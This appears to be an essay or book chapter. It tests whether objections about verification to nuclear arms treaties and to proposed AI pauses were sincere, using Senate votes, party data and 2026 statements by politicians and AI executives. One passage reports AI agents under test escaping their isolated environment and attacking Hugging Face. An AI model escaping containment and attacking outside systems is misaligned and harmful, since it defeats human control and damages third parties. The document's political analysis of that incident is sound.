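Less than four years after rejecting the test ban, the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions of its own. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed the treaty on 24 May 2002. It committed the United States and Russia to cut their deployed long-range warheads from about 6,000 each to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The Senate vote on 6 March 2003 was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003).

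No senator who had called the test ban unverifiable voted against a treaty that had no provisions for verifying compliance. By the consistency test, this looks like bad faith unless the two treaties carried very different risks.

### Missiles in a barn

The Moscow Treaty was three pages long. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, proudly compared it with the roughly 300 pages of START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. The Moscow Treaty did not require either country to destroy a single missile, bomber or warhead, so both could put warheads in storage and bring them back later. Its warhead limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. Either country could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.

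In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2003), Joseph Biden reminded the Senate that conservatives used to say they could not support a treaty unless they were certain the missiles, warheads and submarines had been destroyed. They had warned that Moscow would hide missiles in barns and in the woods. Under the new treaty, Biden said, a country could legally "pile them up in a barn for ready reload".

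He also pointed out that Russia had not said how it defined a "strategic nuclear warhead". Chuck Grassley, who had objected in 1999 that the test ban never defined a "test", was still in the Senate in 2003 and did not vote against a treaty with the same fault.

The lack of verification was mainly Washington's choice. Woolf (2005) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, that Russia wanted definitions, counting rules and elimination rules like those in START when the talks began. James Jeffords, who had left the Republican Party in 2001, told the Senate that Bush had refused Russian proposals for a system to track progress towards the limits. Jeffords criticised Bush's policy, but Woolf's account supports him. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told senators that verification on the Cold War model was "neither required nor appropriate".

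### Richard Lugar's second standard

In 1999 Richard Lugar called the test ban unverifiable and said it had no effective means of enforcement. By 2003 he was chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and managed the Moscow Treaty on the Senate floor. He called its level of verification "sufficient", although its enforcement provisions were weaker than the test ban's. Biden said that if one country missed the treaty's deadline, the other would have little recourse.

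Lugar openly defended using a different standard. He said it had been legitimate to insist on detecting even minor violations during the Cold War, when Soviet cheating could have threatened the survival of the United States, but treaties now had to suit the country's present interests. But the Cold War had already been over for years when he voted against the test ban in 1999. His two votes are easier to reconcile if he was worried then about countries other than Russia, since the test ban was meant to bind every government that might want nuclear weapons.

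Lugar also recalled that most past critics of treaties on long-range weapons had "objected to the constraints these treaties placed on U.S. forces", whereas critics of the Moscow Treaty complained that its constraints were too loose. He had served with those earlier critics for 26 years and had no reason to belittle them, so his remark is good evidence that they had often cared more about limits than about monitoring. He was not talking about the test ban, though.

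Bill Frist, the Republican leader, and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska had also voted against the test ban. Frist now praised the trust between the two governments, and Hagel was glad the negotiators had avoided the "traps" of Cold War arms control. Neither complained in his speech that the United States would be unable to check Russia's compliance. Jesse Helms had retired two months earlier, so he did not vote on this treaty.

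### Was there anything to verify?

Christopher Ford offers the best defence of these senators, which is that the United States wanted to make the cuts anyway. Powell said Washington had decided before the negotiations that it could safely go down to 1,700–2,200 warheads "regardless of what the Russians did". He also said Bush told Putin that Russia could come along or stay where it was. If Russia cheated, the United States would not have given up anything it wanted to keep.

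The model used earlier gives the same result. Suppose again that the benefit B is 10 and the loss L from undetected cheating is 40. If Washington wants the cuts anyway, their cost C is zero. With no monitoring and a 10 per cent chance of Russian cheating, the treaty is worth 10 − 4, or 6, and it stays worthwhile until the chance of cheating reaches 25 per cent. A senator who put C at 11 for the test ban would reject it even with perfect monitoring. He could apply the same formula honestly to both treaties, yet demand no verification for one and reject the other as unverifiable.

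This explanation means the senators weren't hypocrites, but it also supports much of the critics' case. If a senator demands little verification when a treaty requires giving up little, and near-perfect verification when it requires giving up a lot, his vote depends largely on his attitude to the restraint itself. Better monitoring would matter only for treaties between those two extremes.

The claim that Russia was no longer an enemy is less convincing, because the administration did not consistently act on it. In 2002 it asked the Senate to trust Russia to keep a treaty that nobody would verify. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States was also paying to dismantle old Soviet weapons, and the law required the president to certify each year that Russia was committed to the goals of arms control. That same year, the administration asked Congress to waive the requirement because it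 had unresolved concerns about Russian chemical and biological weapons. New dismantling projects stopped for more than six months while Congress argued about the waiver.

Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, raised another difficulty on the day of the vote (Congressional Record, 2003). Both countries still kept thousands of warheads ready to launch within minutes, and she asked why the treaty had not changed that if they were really friends. "Friends don't aim loaded guns at each other", she said. A government can keep its weapons ready in case of a change of regime, but the same caution would also be a reason to verify.

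A better argument was that Russia had little incentive to cheat. Lugar said that Moscow had wanted a limit of 1,500 warheads and could not easily pay for a larger force. Biden put Russia's military budget at about $9 billion, compared with $350–400 billion for the United States. A government might well cheat on a chemical weapons treaty and still keep a promise to scrap missiles it could not afford.

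Lugar also relied on existing inspections. START's inspections would continue until at least 2009, and Nunn-Lugar teams were working with Russians at dismantling sites. At one site, American equipment was being used to dismantle four intercontinental missiles a month. The Moscow Treaty was therefore monitored more than its text suggests. But START was due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline, and the dismantling teams could see only what Russia chose to destroy. Senators who depended on START's inspections could have made extending them a condition of approval, but they settled for an annual report on whether the two governments were considering an extension.

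The Senate also voted 50 to 45 to reject an amendment requiring annual reports on compliance, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6* (2003). That vote is weak evidence that senators were indifferent to cheating, because the resolution of approval already required yearly reports on force levels and on any steps to improve verification. Biden had also promised to oppose every amendment, including those he liked, to protect his bargain with the administration.

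### The same numbers under Clinton

Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, compared Bush's treaty with an earlier plan of Clinton's. In 1997 Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 long-range warheads each, a little above Bush's limit. But the annual defence bills barred the president from going below START's level of 6,000, a restriction Lautenberg blamed on Republicans. Congress repealed it in time for Bush's treaty, and Lautenberg called the Republicans' support for the lower numbers a "welcome change of heart".

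The president's party is an obvious explanation, but the two plans also differed. Byron Dorgan noted that Clinton and Yeltsin had also agreed on a framework for destroying warheads, while Bush's treaty let the United States keep as many in storage as it liked. A Republican could have preferred Bush's version for reasons that had little to do with verification. He might have wanted to be able to rebuild the force quickly. He might also have wanted to keep the larger force in the 1990s as a bargaining chip, because Russia had not yet ratified START II.

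### Supporters who settled for less

Democrats who had defended the test ban complained about the Moscow Treaty's lack of verification and then voted for the treaty. Dorgan said it was "not much better than nothing". Dick Durbin of Illinois listed the missing verification among the treaty's faults but said in the same speech that he would vote for it. Biden admitted that it had no verification provisions but thought that good faith, START's inspections and the Nunn-Lugar programme "may be a good substitute".

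In 1999 these Democrats had argued that monitoring stations and on-site inspections made the test ban verifiable enough, but four years later they accepted a treaty with neither. They can give the same excuse as the Republicans, that a treaty requiring little can do little harm if the other side breaks it. But their complaint about verification evidently did not decide their votes either. Jeffords and Dorgan mainly wanted both countries to destroy warheads, and they would probably still have been disappointed if inspectors had been allowed to count the ones in storage.

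Supporters of a treaty can also be lenient about violations after the fact. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, a type of missile the 1987 treaty had required the Soviets to eliminate. Until then Washington had not known that the Soviets had supplied 72 of them to three allies. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. But Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the United States had not asked about such missiles, partly to avoid discussing similar ones in West Germany. He wanted to weigh violations against what the treaty had achieved, including the destruction of all the missiles the Soviets had declared.

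By that measure, the 72 missiles equalled about 4 per cent of the number destroyed and hardly changed the military balance. Hafemeister was applying the "adequate" standard consistently. A sceptic could reply that the United States learned about the missiles from an announcement, not from its own monitoring, and that the next surprise might be bigger.

### Too weak and too intrusive

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. International inspectors visit plants that governments have declared, and a member can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted for it, as did 29 of the 55 Republicans, including Trent Lott and Lugar. Helms and Jon Kyl voted against it.

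Some opponents said that the inspections were too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for American companies. Both complaints can be true at once. A pesticide manufacturer in Ohio has to declare its plant, fill in forms and let in foreign inspectors who might learn its trade secrets. A government that wants nerve gas can make it in a small workshop that it never declares. Inspection would then burden honest companies without much threatening governments that cheat, so in the model it would raise C a good deal and d only slightly.

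The complaints do conflict when someone tries to fix both, because more intrusive inspections would catch more cheats but also expose more trade secrets. The rules apply to every member, so a senator cannot get tougher inspections in Iran without accepting them in Ohio. One of the Senate's conditions for approval barred sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. If every country insisted on the same exemption, inspectors would have to rely on laboratories in the country they were inspecting.

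A senator who supported that condition while calling the inspections too weak in effect wanted different rules for the United States than for everybody else. He might have been sincere, since many sceptics believe that the United States keeps its treaties and its adversaries do not. But other governments would never agree to such a treaty, so no realistic improvement in verification could have won him over. He could have shown which complaint mattered more by saying which he would drop if the other were fixed.

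Supporters also had to choose between detection and votes. They accepted the condition on samples because the convention might have failed without such concessions.

### Votes by party

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements since 1963 and how each party's senators voted on them. The next table averages the paper's percentages for the 14 agreements that came to a vote, counting each agreement equally.

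| Agreements | Average Republican support | Average Democratic support |
|---|---|---|
| Nine signed by Republican presidents, 1972–2002 | 95% | 99% |
| Three signed by Democratic presidents in the 1960s | 85% | 90% |
| Two signed by Democratic presidents since 1990 | 20% | 95% |

Democrats supported treaties from presidents of either party. Republicans supported nearly everything their own presidents signed and most of what Kennedy and Johnson signed, but few voted for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty or for New START, Obama's 2010 treaty with Russia. New START restored inspections but got 32 per cent of Republican votes, while George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own, got all of them.

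The last row covers only two treaties, so one unusual vote could change it a lot. The list also has some small errors, giving the Moscow vote as 94 to 0 and its date as 2002. Republican presidents got all nine of their agreements approved and Democratic presidents got four of six, but Kreps and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in ratification rates. If two failures fell at random among 15 agreements, both would be among the Democrats' six about 14 per cent of the time.

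The George H. W. Bush administration signed both START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the Senate voted on both under a Republican majority while Clinton was president. START II won 91 per cent of the Republican votes and the convention 53 per cent. More than a third of Republican senators therefore seem to have been responding to something other than which president had signed the treaty or was in office. The difference could have been verification, since counting missile silos is much easier than finding a chemical workshop. It could also have been the burden on American companies, or doubts about a treaty that governments like Iran's could join and ignore.

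*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) used historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions to study the opposition to New START. It concluded that polarization and electoral politics explained the opposition better than ideology alone. Obama held the vote after the midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support him. If the date of an election can change votes, some senators were not deciding purely on the treaty's merits. But those senators were moderates, so their behaviour is weak evidence about committed opponents like Kyl.

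*Brakeman or booster* compared 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 using qualitative comparative analysis. This method records whether each of several conditions was present in each case, then looks for combinations that go with support for a treaty or rejection of it. It does not estimate how many votes each condition was worth. The study found that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate was one of the factors that contributed to the decline of American arms control since the Cold War. This finding is consistent with either sincere or insincere objections, because sceptics could block a treaty either way.

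### Why hawks get treaties more cheaply

People often say that only a hawk like Nixon could have gone to China. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove could have gone too, but would have had to pay more at home. Their model starts with how much a politician wants to spend on defence:

$$U_i = (1 - m_D) + g_i\,\frac{m_D}{m_D + m_F}$$

Here m<sub>D</sub> is the share of resources the country spends on its military, m<sub>F</sub> is the share its rival spends, and g<sub>i</sub> measures how much politician i cares about the contest with the rival compared with domestic spending. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

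Suppose, using invented numbers, that both countries spend 25 per cent. A politician with g at 1 is content with that. A hawk with g at 1.44 would like to spend 35 per cent, and a dove with g at 0.64 would like to spend 15 per cent, even if the rival cuts nothing. The dove might therefore sign a treaty he expects the other side to break, because it gives him cover for cuts he wants anyway. The hawk would sign only if he had good reason to think the other side would comply.

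Most senators know less than the president about whether the other side will comply and whether monitoring would catch cheating. Suppose a senator thinks compliance is 60 per cent likely. If a hawkish president signs the treaty, the senator should become much more confident, because a hawk would not have signed a bad one. He should stay at 60 per cent if a dovish president signs the same treaty. He could then honestly think the same satellites were good enough to monitor Nixon's treaty but not Carter's.

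A dovish president can overcome this by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject and whom other senators trust. That senator will usually want something in return, such as more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative even if everyone knows about the trade, because the senator would have demanded more to endorse a dangerous treaty. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

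They tested the idea by comparing SALT I with SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty with New START. In 1972 Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a new submarine and a new bomber to secure their support for SALT I. Henry Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". The Senate voted 88 to 2 for the half of SALT I that limited offensive missiles. Few senators worried much about verification, although SALT I depended on satellites just as SALT II would. SALT II was harder to monitor, however, because it limited more features of the missiles.

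Carter had to accept defence spending he did not want. In December 1979 he announced an increase of around 4 per cent, close to what Sam Nunn had asked for. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to warn him that the United States was still falling behind. Carter's staff had predicted in May that Howard Baker would look for a way to support SALT II while making the administration "pay a huge and well-publicized price". Obama later won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons.

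In these cases, hawkish senators bargained harder with Democratic presidents, and much of what they wanted was weapons. Four treaties are too few to rule out other causes, such as Soviet behaviour, which was worse in 1979 than in 1972. But if the argument is right, Republicans could demand more from a Democratic president without being partisan.

### What a party-line vote can hide

A large gap between the parties' votes can arise without partisanship. Suppose 80 per cent of Republican senators and 20 per cent of Democratic senators sincerely distrust Moscow, and that those who distrust it vote against a treaty while the rest vote for it. The treaty would then get the votes of 20 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats. The 60-point gap would come entirely from sincere distrust being more common among Republicans.

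Researchers want to compare Republicans and Democrats who are equally hawkish, but they cannot measure hawkishness directly. Kreps and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE, which scores politicians from left to right based on their votes in Congress. A senator who often votes with his party out of loyalty will get a score close to those of its other members, so the scores partly measure the loyalty that researchers want to separate from ideology.

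More roll-call votes would not show whether partisanship or hawkishness led a senator to oppose a treaty. In the model, a senator of the other party gains something from denying the president a victory. For every senator with some of this partisan motive, a more hawkish senator without it would vote the same way. Kreps and colleagues conclude that hawkishness and partisan bias are "empirically difficult to distinguish". Barry Goldwater announced that SALT II was verifiable while still opposing it, and that statement is better evidence of his motives than his vote would have been.

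Polarization makes ratification harder whichever motive drives senators. As the parties move apart, a Democratic president needs votes from senators who are both more hawkish and more eager to see him fail, so he has to concede more to win them. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to bypass the Senate more often by making executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote.

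## What do opponents of AI restraint object to?

No treaty limiting the development of advanced AI has come before the Senate. Opponents of AI restraint, meaning an agreed limit, slowdown or pause in that development, have given their reasons in interviews, press releases, columns and bills, which commit them to much less than a vote on a treaty would. Nobody has offered them a verified agreement, so we can't use the remedy test yet. But we can apply the sufficiency test by asking whether a speaker has said he would accept an agreement with good enough verification or would reject it anyway.

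Most opponents of AI restraint haven't said whether better verification would change their minds. But they do give reasons for their opposition, and we can often work out which of those reasons would remain if everyone could be certain that China was complying.

### What Bernie Sanders proposed

Much of the argument in 2026 was about several proposals from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. The proposals depended on China to different degrees.

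In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. In late April he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the dangers. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described this as a break with both parties, which treated AI as a race between the two countries. In May, before President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Sanders used his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* to ask both men for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which he defined as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

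His campaign became more urgent after July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were losing control of their technology. Three weeks later, his Fox News article *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI* urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear limits.

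Sanders did not explain in the article how either country would check on the other. The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* noted that he also didn't say how long the pause would last or what would end it. Leaving out verification was strange given his historical example, since the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 sent inspectors into both countries.

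On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, introduced a bill that would go further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

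Sanders and Casar don't make the American pause depend on a Chinese one. The new agency would monitor advanced systems in the United States from development onwards, but their summary includes no method for checking what a foreign government is doing.

Their definition of superintelligence could also cause trouble, because its wording varies. In the summary, it covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human abilities across "most domains". An inspector could reach opposite conclusions about the same system under the two wordings. Paul Nitze made the same kind of complaint about SALT II.

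### "China does not need to cheat"

Anang Mittal, who had worked for the Republican congressional leaders Mike Johnson and Mitch McConnell, gave the most detailed reply to Sanders in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*. He began with a verification problem. Nuclear treaties cover physical objects in known places, he wrote, while people can copy, compress, modify and share the knowledge in an AI model all over the world. He complained that Sanders never said what would take the place of the warhead in an AI agreement, and asked whether a pause would forbid training new models, improving old ones, or letting programmers alter existing ones.

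Mittal then argued that "China does not need to cheat for Sanders's idea to fail". China might exempt its military research from the agreement, dispute American measurements, or decide that a particular model fell below the agreed threshold. He also saw no reason for China to agree, since it considers AI strategically vital.

Better verification would help with only some of this. If both countries accepted a reliable way of measuring models, it would be harder for Beijing to dispute the results or claim that a model was below the threshold. Negotiators would have to use the text of the agreement to deal with a military exemption. No inspection system can give China a reason to sign, although if Beijing trusted the verification, it might be less afraid that the United States would cheat.

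Mittal comes close to stating a condition. He says Chinese laboratories will keep improving their models unless Beijing "accepts comparable limits and actually enforces them". If it did both, one of his main objections would disappear. But he never says that he would then support a pause, and he has another objection unrelated to China. He expects a pause to require government permits, under rules that the largest companies would help to write and could easily afford to follow. He compares this to the licences that Indian governments once required of businesses, which he says protected big firms from small competitors. Even if China complied perfectly, American officials would still have to decide what each American company could do.

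This objection may also apply to Mittal's own alternative. He favours guardrails for the largest models, AI agents with internet access, and AI tools connected to biological laboratories. Officials would have to define those categories too, and large companies would want to help write the definitions. He could answer that a few narrow rules would do less damage than a general pause, but then he would be objecting to the extent of the limits themselves.

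He also thinks AI companies have exaggerated the danger, and accuses them of "manufacturing this panic". Yet he calls the attack on Hugging Face a serious security incident. He seems to think the risks already demonstrated deserve rules but the predicted catastrophe does not. Someone who believes this has little to gain from a pause, however well the two countries could verify it.

### The case against pausing even if China pauses

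Sanders's other critics mostly argued against the version of his proposal in which the United States stops alone. Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), said in a statement on the day Sanders announced the bill that China would not stop developing advanced AI "simply because the United States does". The Texas Association of Business (2026) said the earlier moratorium on data centres "hands the future to China". A column on the conservative site Townhall (2026) accused Sanders of threatening jobs and holding back American innovation.

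The warning about China is a fair criticism of the bill, which would pause American development first and look for agreements afterwards, but less so of the proposal in the Fox News article, where Sanders said that the pause had to be international. Critics who address only the bill haven't said what they think of an international pause.

But Castro gave other reasons that would apply to both. He said more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers "remain speculative". If both countries verifiably stopped, Americans would still have to wait for those benefits. He supports safety research and testing alongside development, but his statement contains no condition under which he would accept a ban, and he ended by saying that America should lead in advanced AI.

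The next table separates the objections to an American pause from the objections to a pause that China verifiably joins.

| Objection | If the United States pauses alone | If China pauses too and the United States can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| China would keep going | Applies in full | Answered |
| The country would lose medical and economic benefits | Applies, though Americans could buy some of them from abroad | Applies, and perhaps more strongly, because China would not be producing them either |
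| The United States would lose its lead | Applies in full | Partly answered: a freeze could preserve the lead, but the United States could not extend it |
| Permits would favour large firms and empower officials | Applies in full | Still applies, and inspections could add to the rules |
| The danger is overstated | Applies in full | Still applies |

Only the first objection would go away completely. Critics who raise it may still be sincere, because it is an excellent reason to oppose a pause by one country. But when an opponent gives all five reasons, we don't learn much about how he would respond to an agreement that removed the first.

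### Trump, Vance and second place

In 2025 Vice President JD Vance questioned whether China would also pause if the United States did. Of all the administration's objections, this is the one verification could do the most to address, because reliable evidence of a Chinese pause would answer his question. But asking it did not commit him to supporting a pause if China would pause too.

President Trump has given several reasons for opposing AI restraint, and two that he gave in September 2026 did not concern China's honesty. He telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told him that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. When technology executives asked that month for regulation and a slower pace, he replied that all the country needed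 was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

His comments before Xi's visit to Washington are more revealing. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and adding, "That is China's position also." As he described it, neither government wanted an agreement; he was not complaining that China would break one. After the summit, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

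Trump sounded more flexible in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, just after Democrats won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails", he said, but he did not want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had none. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he also said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

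Taken literally, this position is conditional, because a verified agreement that restrained both countries equally would not put the United States in second place. It might even protect the lead Trump says the country has. But he has not said he would accept such an agreement, and in the same interview he gave reasons to doubt that he would. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump called himself an AI optimist and said that whoever wins the race wins. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned executives who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed.

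Douthat also challenged the claim that China had no guardrails, pointing out that it had those of a totalitarian state. Trump acknowledged that whatever Xi says becomes law there. This matters for verification because a government with that much control over its companies could enforce a pause, but could also order a secret project.

Trump's change in tone between September and November followed an election. He did not say he had become more confident about monitoring Chinese laboratories, and guardrails on American companies would not require him to monitor those laboratories. The change is some evidence that his position can shift for reasons unrelated to verification.

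### A resolution in favour of staying ahead

In 2025 Senators Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) sponsored a resolution on preserving American "primacy" in AI, joined by Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) and Dave McCormick (R-Pennsylvania). According to the text, quoted in Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, American dominance in AI would give the country advantages in military power, economic strength, science and geopolitical influence. Coons added that American "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race".

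A senator who wants equal security could get it from an agreement that both countries kept. But a treaty of equal limits would not keep the United States ahead, however well it was monitored, so it would not satisfy a senator who wants dominance. SALT II's equal ceilings had the same drawback for Americans who wanted superiority over the Soviet Union.

The resolution is still imperfect evidence of how its sponsors would vote on a treaty. They wrote it to keep advanced chips away from China when Trump had been considering selling them, and nobody was proposing an agreement to limit both countries. Coons may also value dominance mainly because he distrusts China and thinks dominance is the only way to be safe from it. If so, a well-verified agreement might offer him another way. This seems less likely for Cotton, who said that "we must do everything to protect American AI dominance".

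A later bill separates concern about monitoring from the wish to stay ahead. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, describes two things the Commerce Department would have to certify before certain advanced chips could go to foreign adversaries. The first is that the buyer would not use the chips to support military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and the second is that the sale would not harm America's technological advantage. A Chinese company could satisfy the first requirement by giving inspectors complete access to its data centres and still fail the second, because even peaceful use of the chips could help China catch up.

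Banks, an Indiana Republican, said the winner of the AI arms race would determine "the future of global military superiority". His cosponsors included Cotton and three Democrats, among them Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Warren gave a more economic reason, saying that China copies American technology and then puts American companies out of business. The senators' support for a bill restricting China's access to chips doesn't show whether they would accept limits on American laboratories.

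At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said the United States could not let China gain a technological edge. Several Republicans argued that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors, according to *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026). Elizabeth Warren said Congress could "no longer be a bystander" as the risks from AI grew.

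Some Democrats made a related argument against the Trump administration. In June the administration had ordered export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide, and it had separately asked OpenAI to limit access to one of its own. In August Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Coons and three other Democratic senators wrote that such unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes their letter and a reply from Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who thought companies chose Chinese models mostly because they were cheap and easy to adapt, but agreed that Washington's unpredictability made things worse.

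The five senators objected to arbitrary government power and lost business. They were not against regulation as such, since they wanted clear rules. Verifying China's conduct would not affect the government's arbitrary power, and it would affect lost business only if it came with an agreement that also restrained Chinese companies.

These statements also suggest that the Democrats' success in the midterms does not guarantee support for a pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress of the time, which Republicans controlled. But Coons and Klobuchar had backed a resolution that treats AI as a race to win. Views on AI don't follow party lines neatly on the right either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's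 former strategist, both opposed data centres.

### Executives who would slow down if others did

The heads of several AI companies have said they would support restraint if others joined, a kind of condition missing from most opponents' remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. The next month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries slowed down too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes both statements.

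Hassabis's condition is close to a demand for verification, since he would need a way to know what the others were doing. By the sufficiency test, he and Amodei are conditional supporters of restraint. This classification calls for caution, because such a promise is easy to make while no international pause is on offer. An executive can say he would stop if everyone else did, keep building, and blame his rivals.

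Amodei went further in September with an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. These statements are more credible than the ones from earlier in the year because they put all three men at odds with a president whose goodwill is valuable to their companies. But outside evaluators at Anthropic can't tell anyone what a laboratory in China is doing, and Anthropic did not commit to slowing down by itself.

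Mittal's suspicion that large companies would benefit from a permit system also applies here. A company that is already ahead might welcome a limit that keeps others from catching up. That motive is harder to attribute to the employees who endorsed the Sanders bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change for the foreseeable future. The bill would stop part of their employers' business and did not require China to stop first, so both seem to want restraint even without the assurance that Hassabis asked for.

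### What Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American plans on 10 November, a week before the leaders' next summit, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

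Neither government would have to give up any AI development under these plans, so there is little to verify. But Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how either government could convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The warning channel would let one government explain the intrusion, but the other would still need a reason to believe the explanation.

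Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, but he considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If Chan is right about Trump, Trump's opposition to AI restraint depends partly on which country is ahead. A president who felt China catching up might refuse to talk even if he could monitor every Chinese laboratory.

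### Why people ask for such different amounts of verification

The earlier model helps explain why Sanders wrote so little about verification while Hassabis made his support depend on knowing what others were doing. As before, B is the benefit of the other side's restraint, C is what a side gives up by restraining itself, L is the loss from undetected cheating, and the numbers are invented.

Someone who expects the United States to win the race will give C a high value, because a limit would give up that victory and any medicines and profits from the banned systems. If he also thinks the danger is overstated and China is behind, he will give B a low value. With C at 11 and B at 4, the agreement is worth −7 to him even if detection is certain.

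Sanders believes that superintelligence would be a disaster no matter who built it, so he would think the US loses almost nothing by giving it up. L may also be small for him, because he expects a race between the two countries without an agreement to be as terrible as secret Chinese development. With B at 10, C at 0, L at 10 and an even chance of cheating, the agreement is worth 5 to him even without monitoring. An executive who worries about the technology but whose company would lose a lot by stopping is more like the earlier senator with C at 9, who needed near-certain detection.

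This makes Sanders's silence understandable, but an agreement needs the support of people who value restraint less than he does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the same fear as Sanders and makes verification central because the United States and China don't trust each other. In answer to Mittal's question about the warhead, it proposes that the two countries limit how much computation anyone can use to train a model, and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

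## Whom could better AI verification move?

Computation is the easiest part of AI development to check because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, while data and algorithms can be copied in moments. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work.

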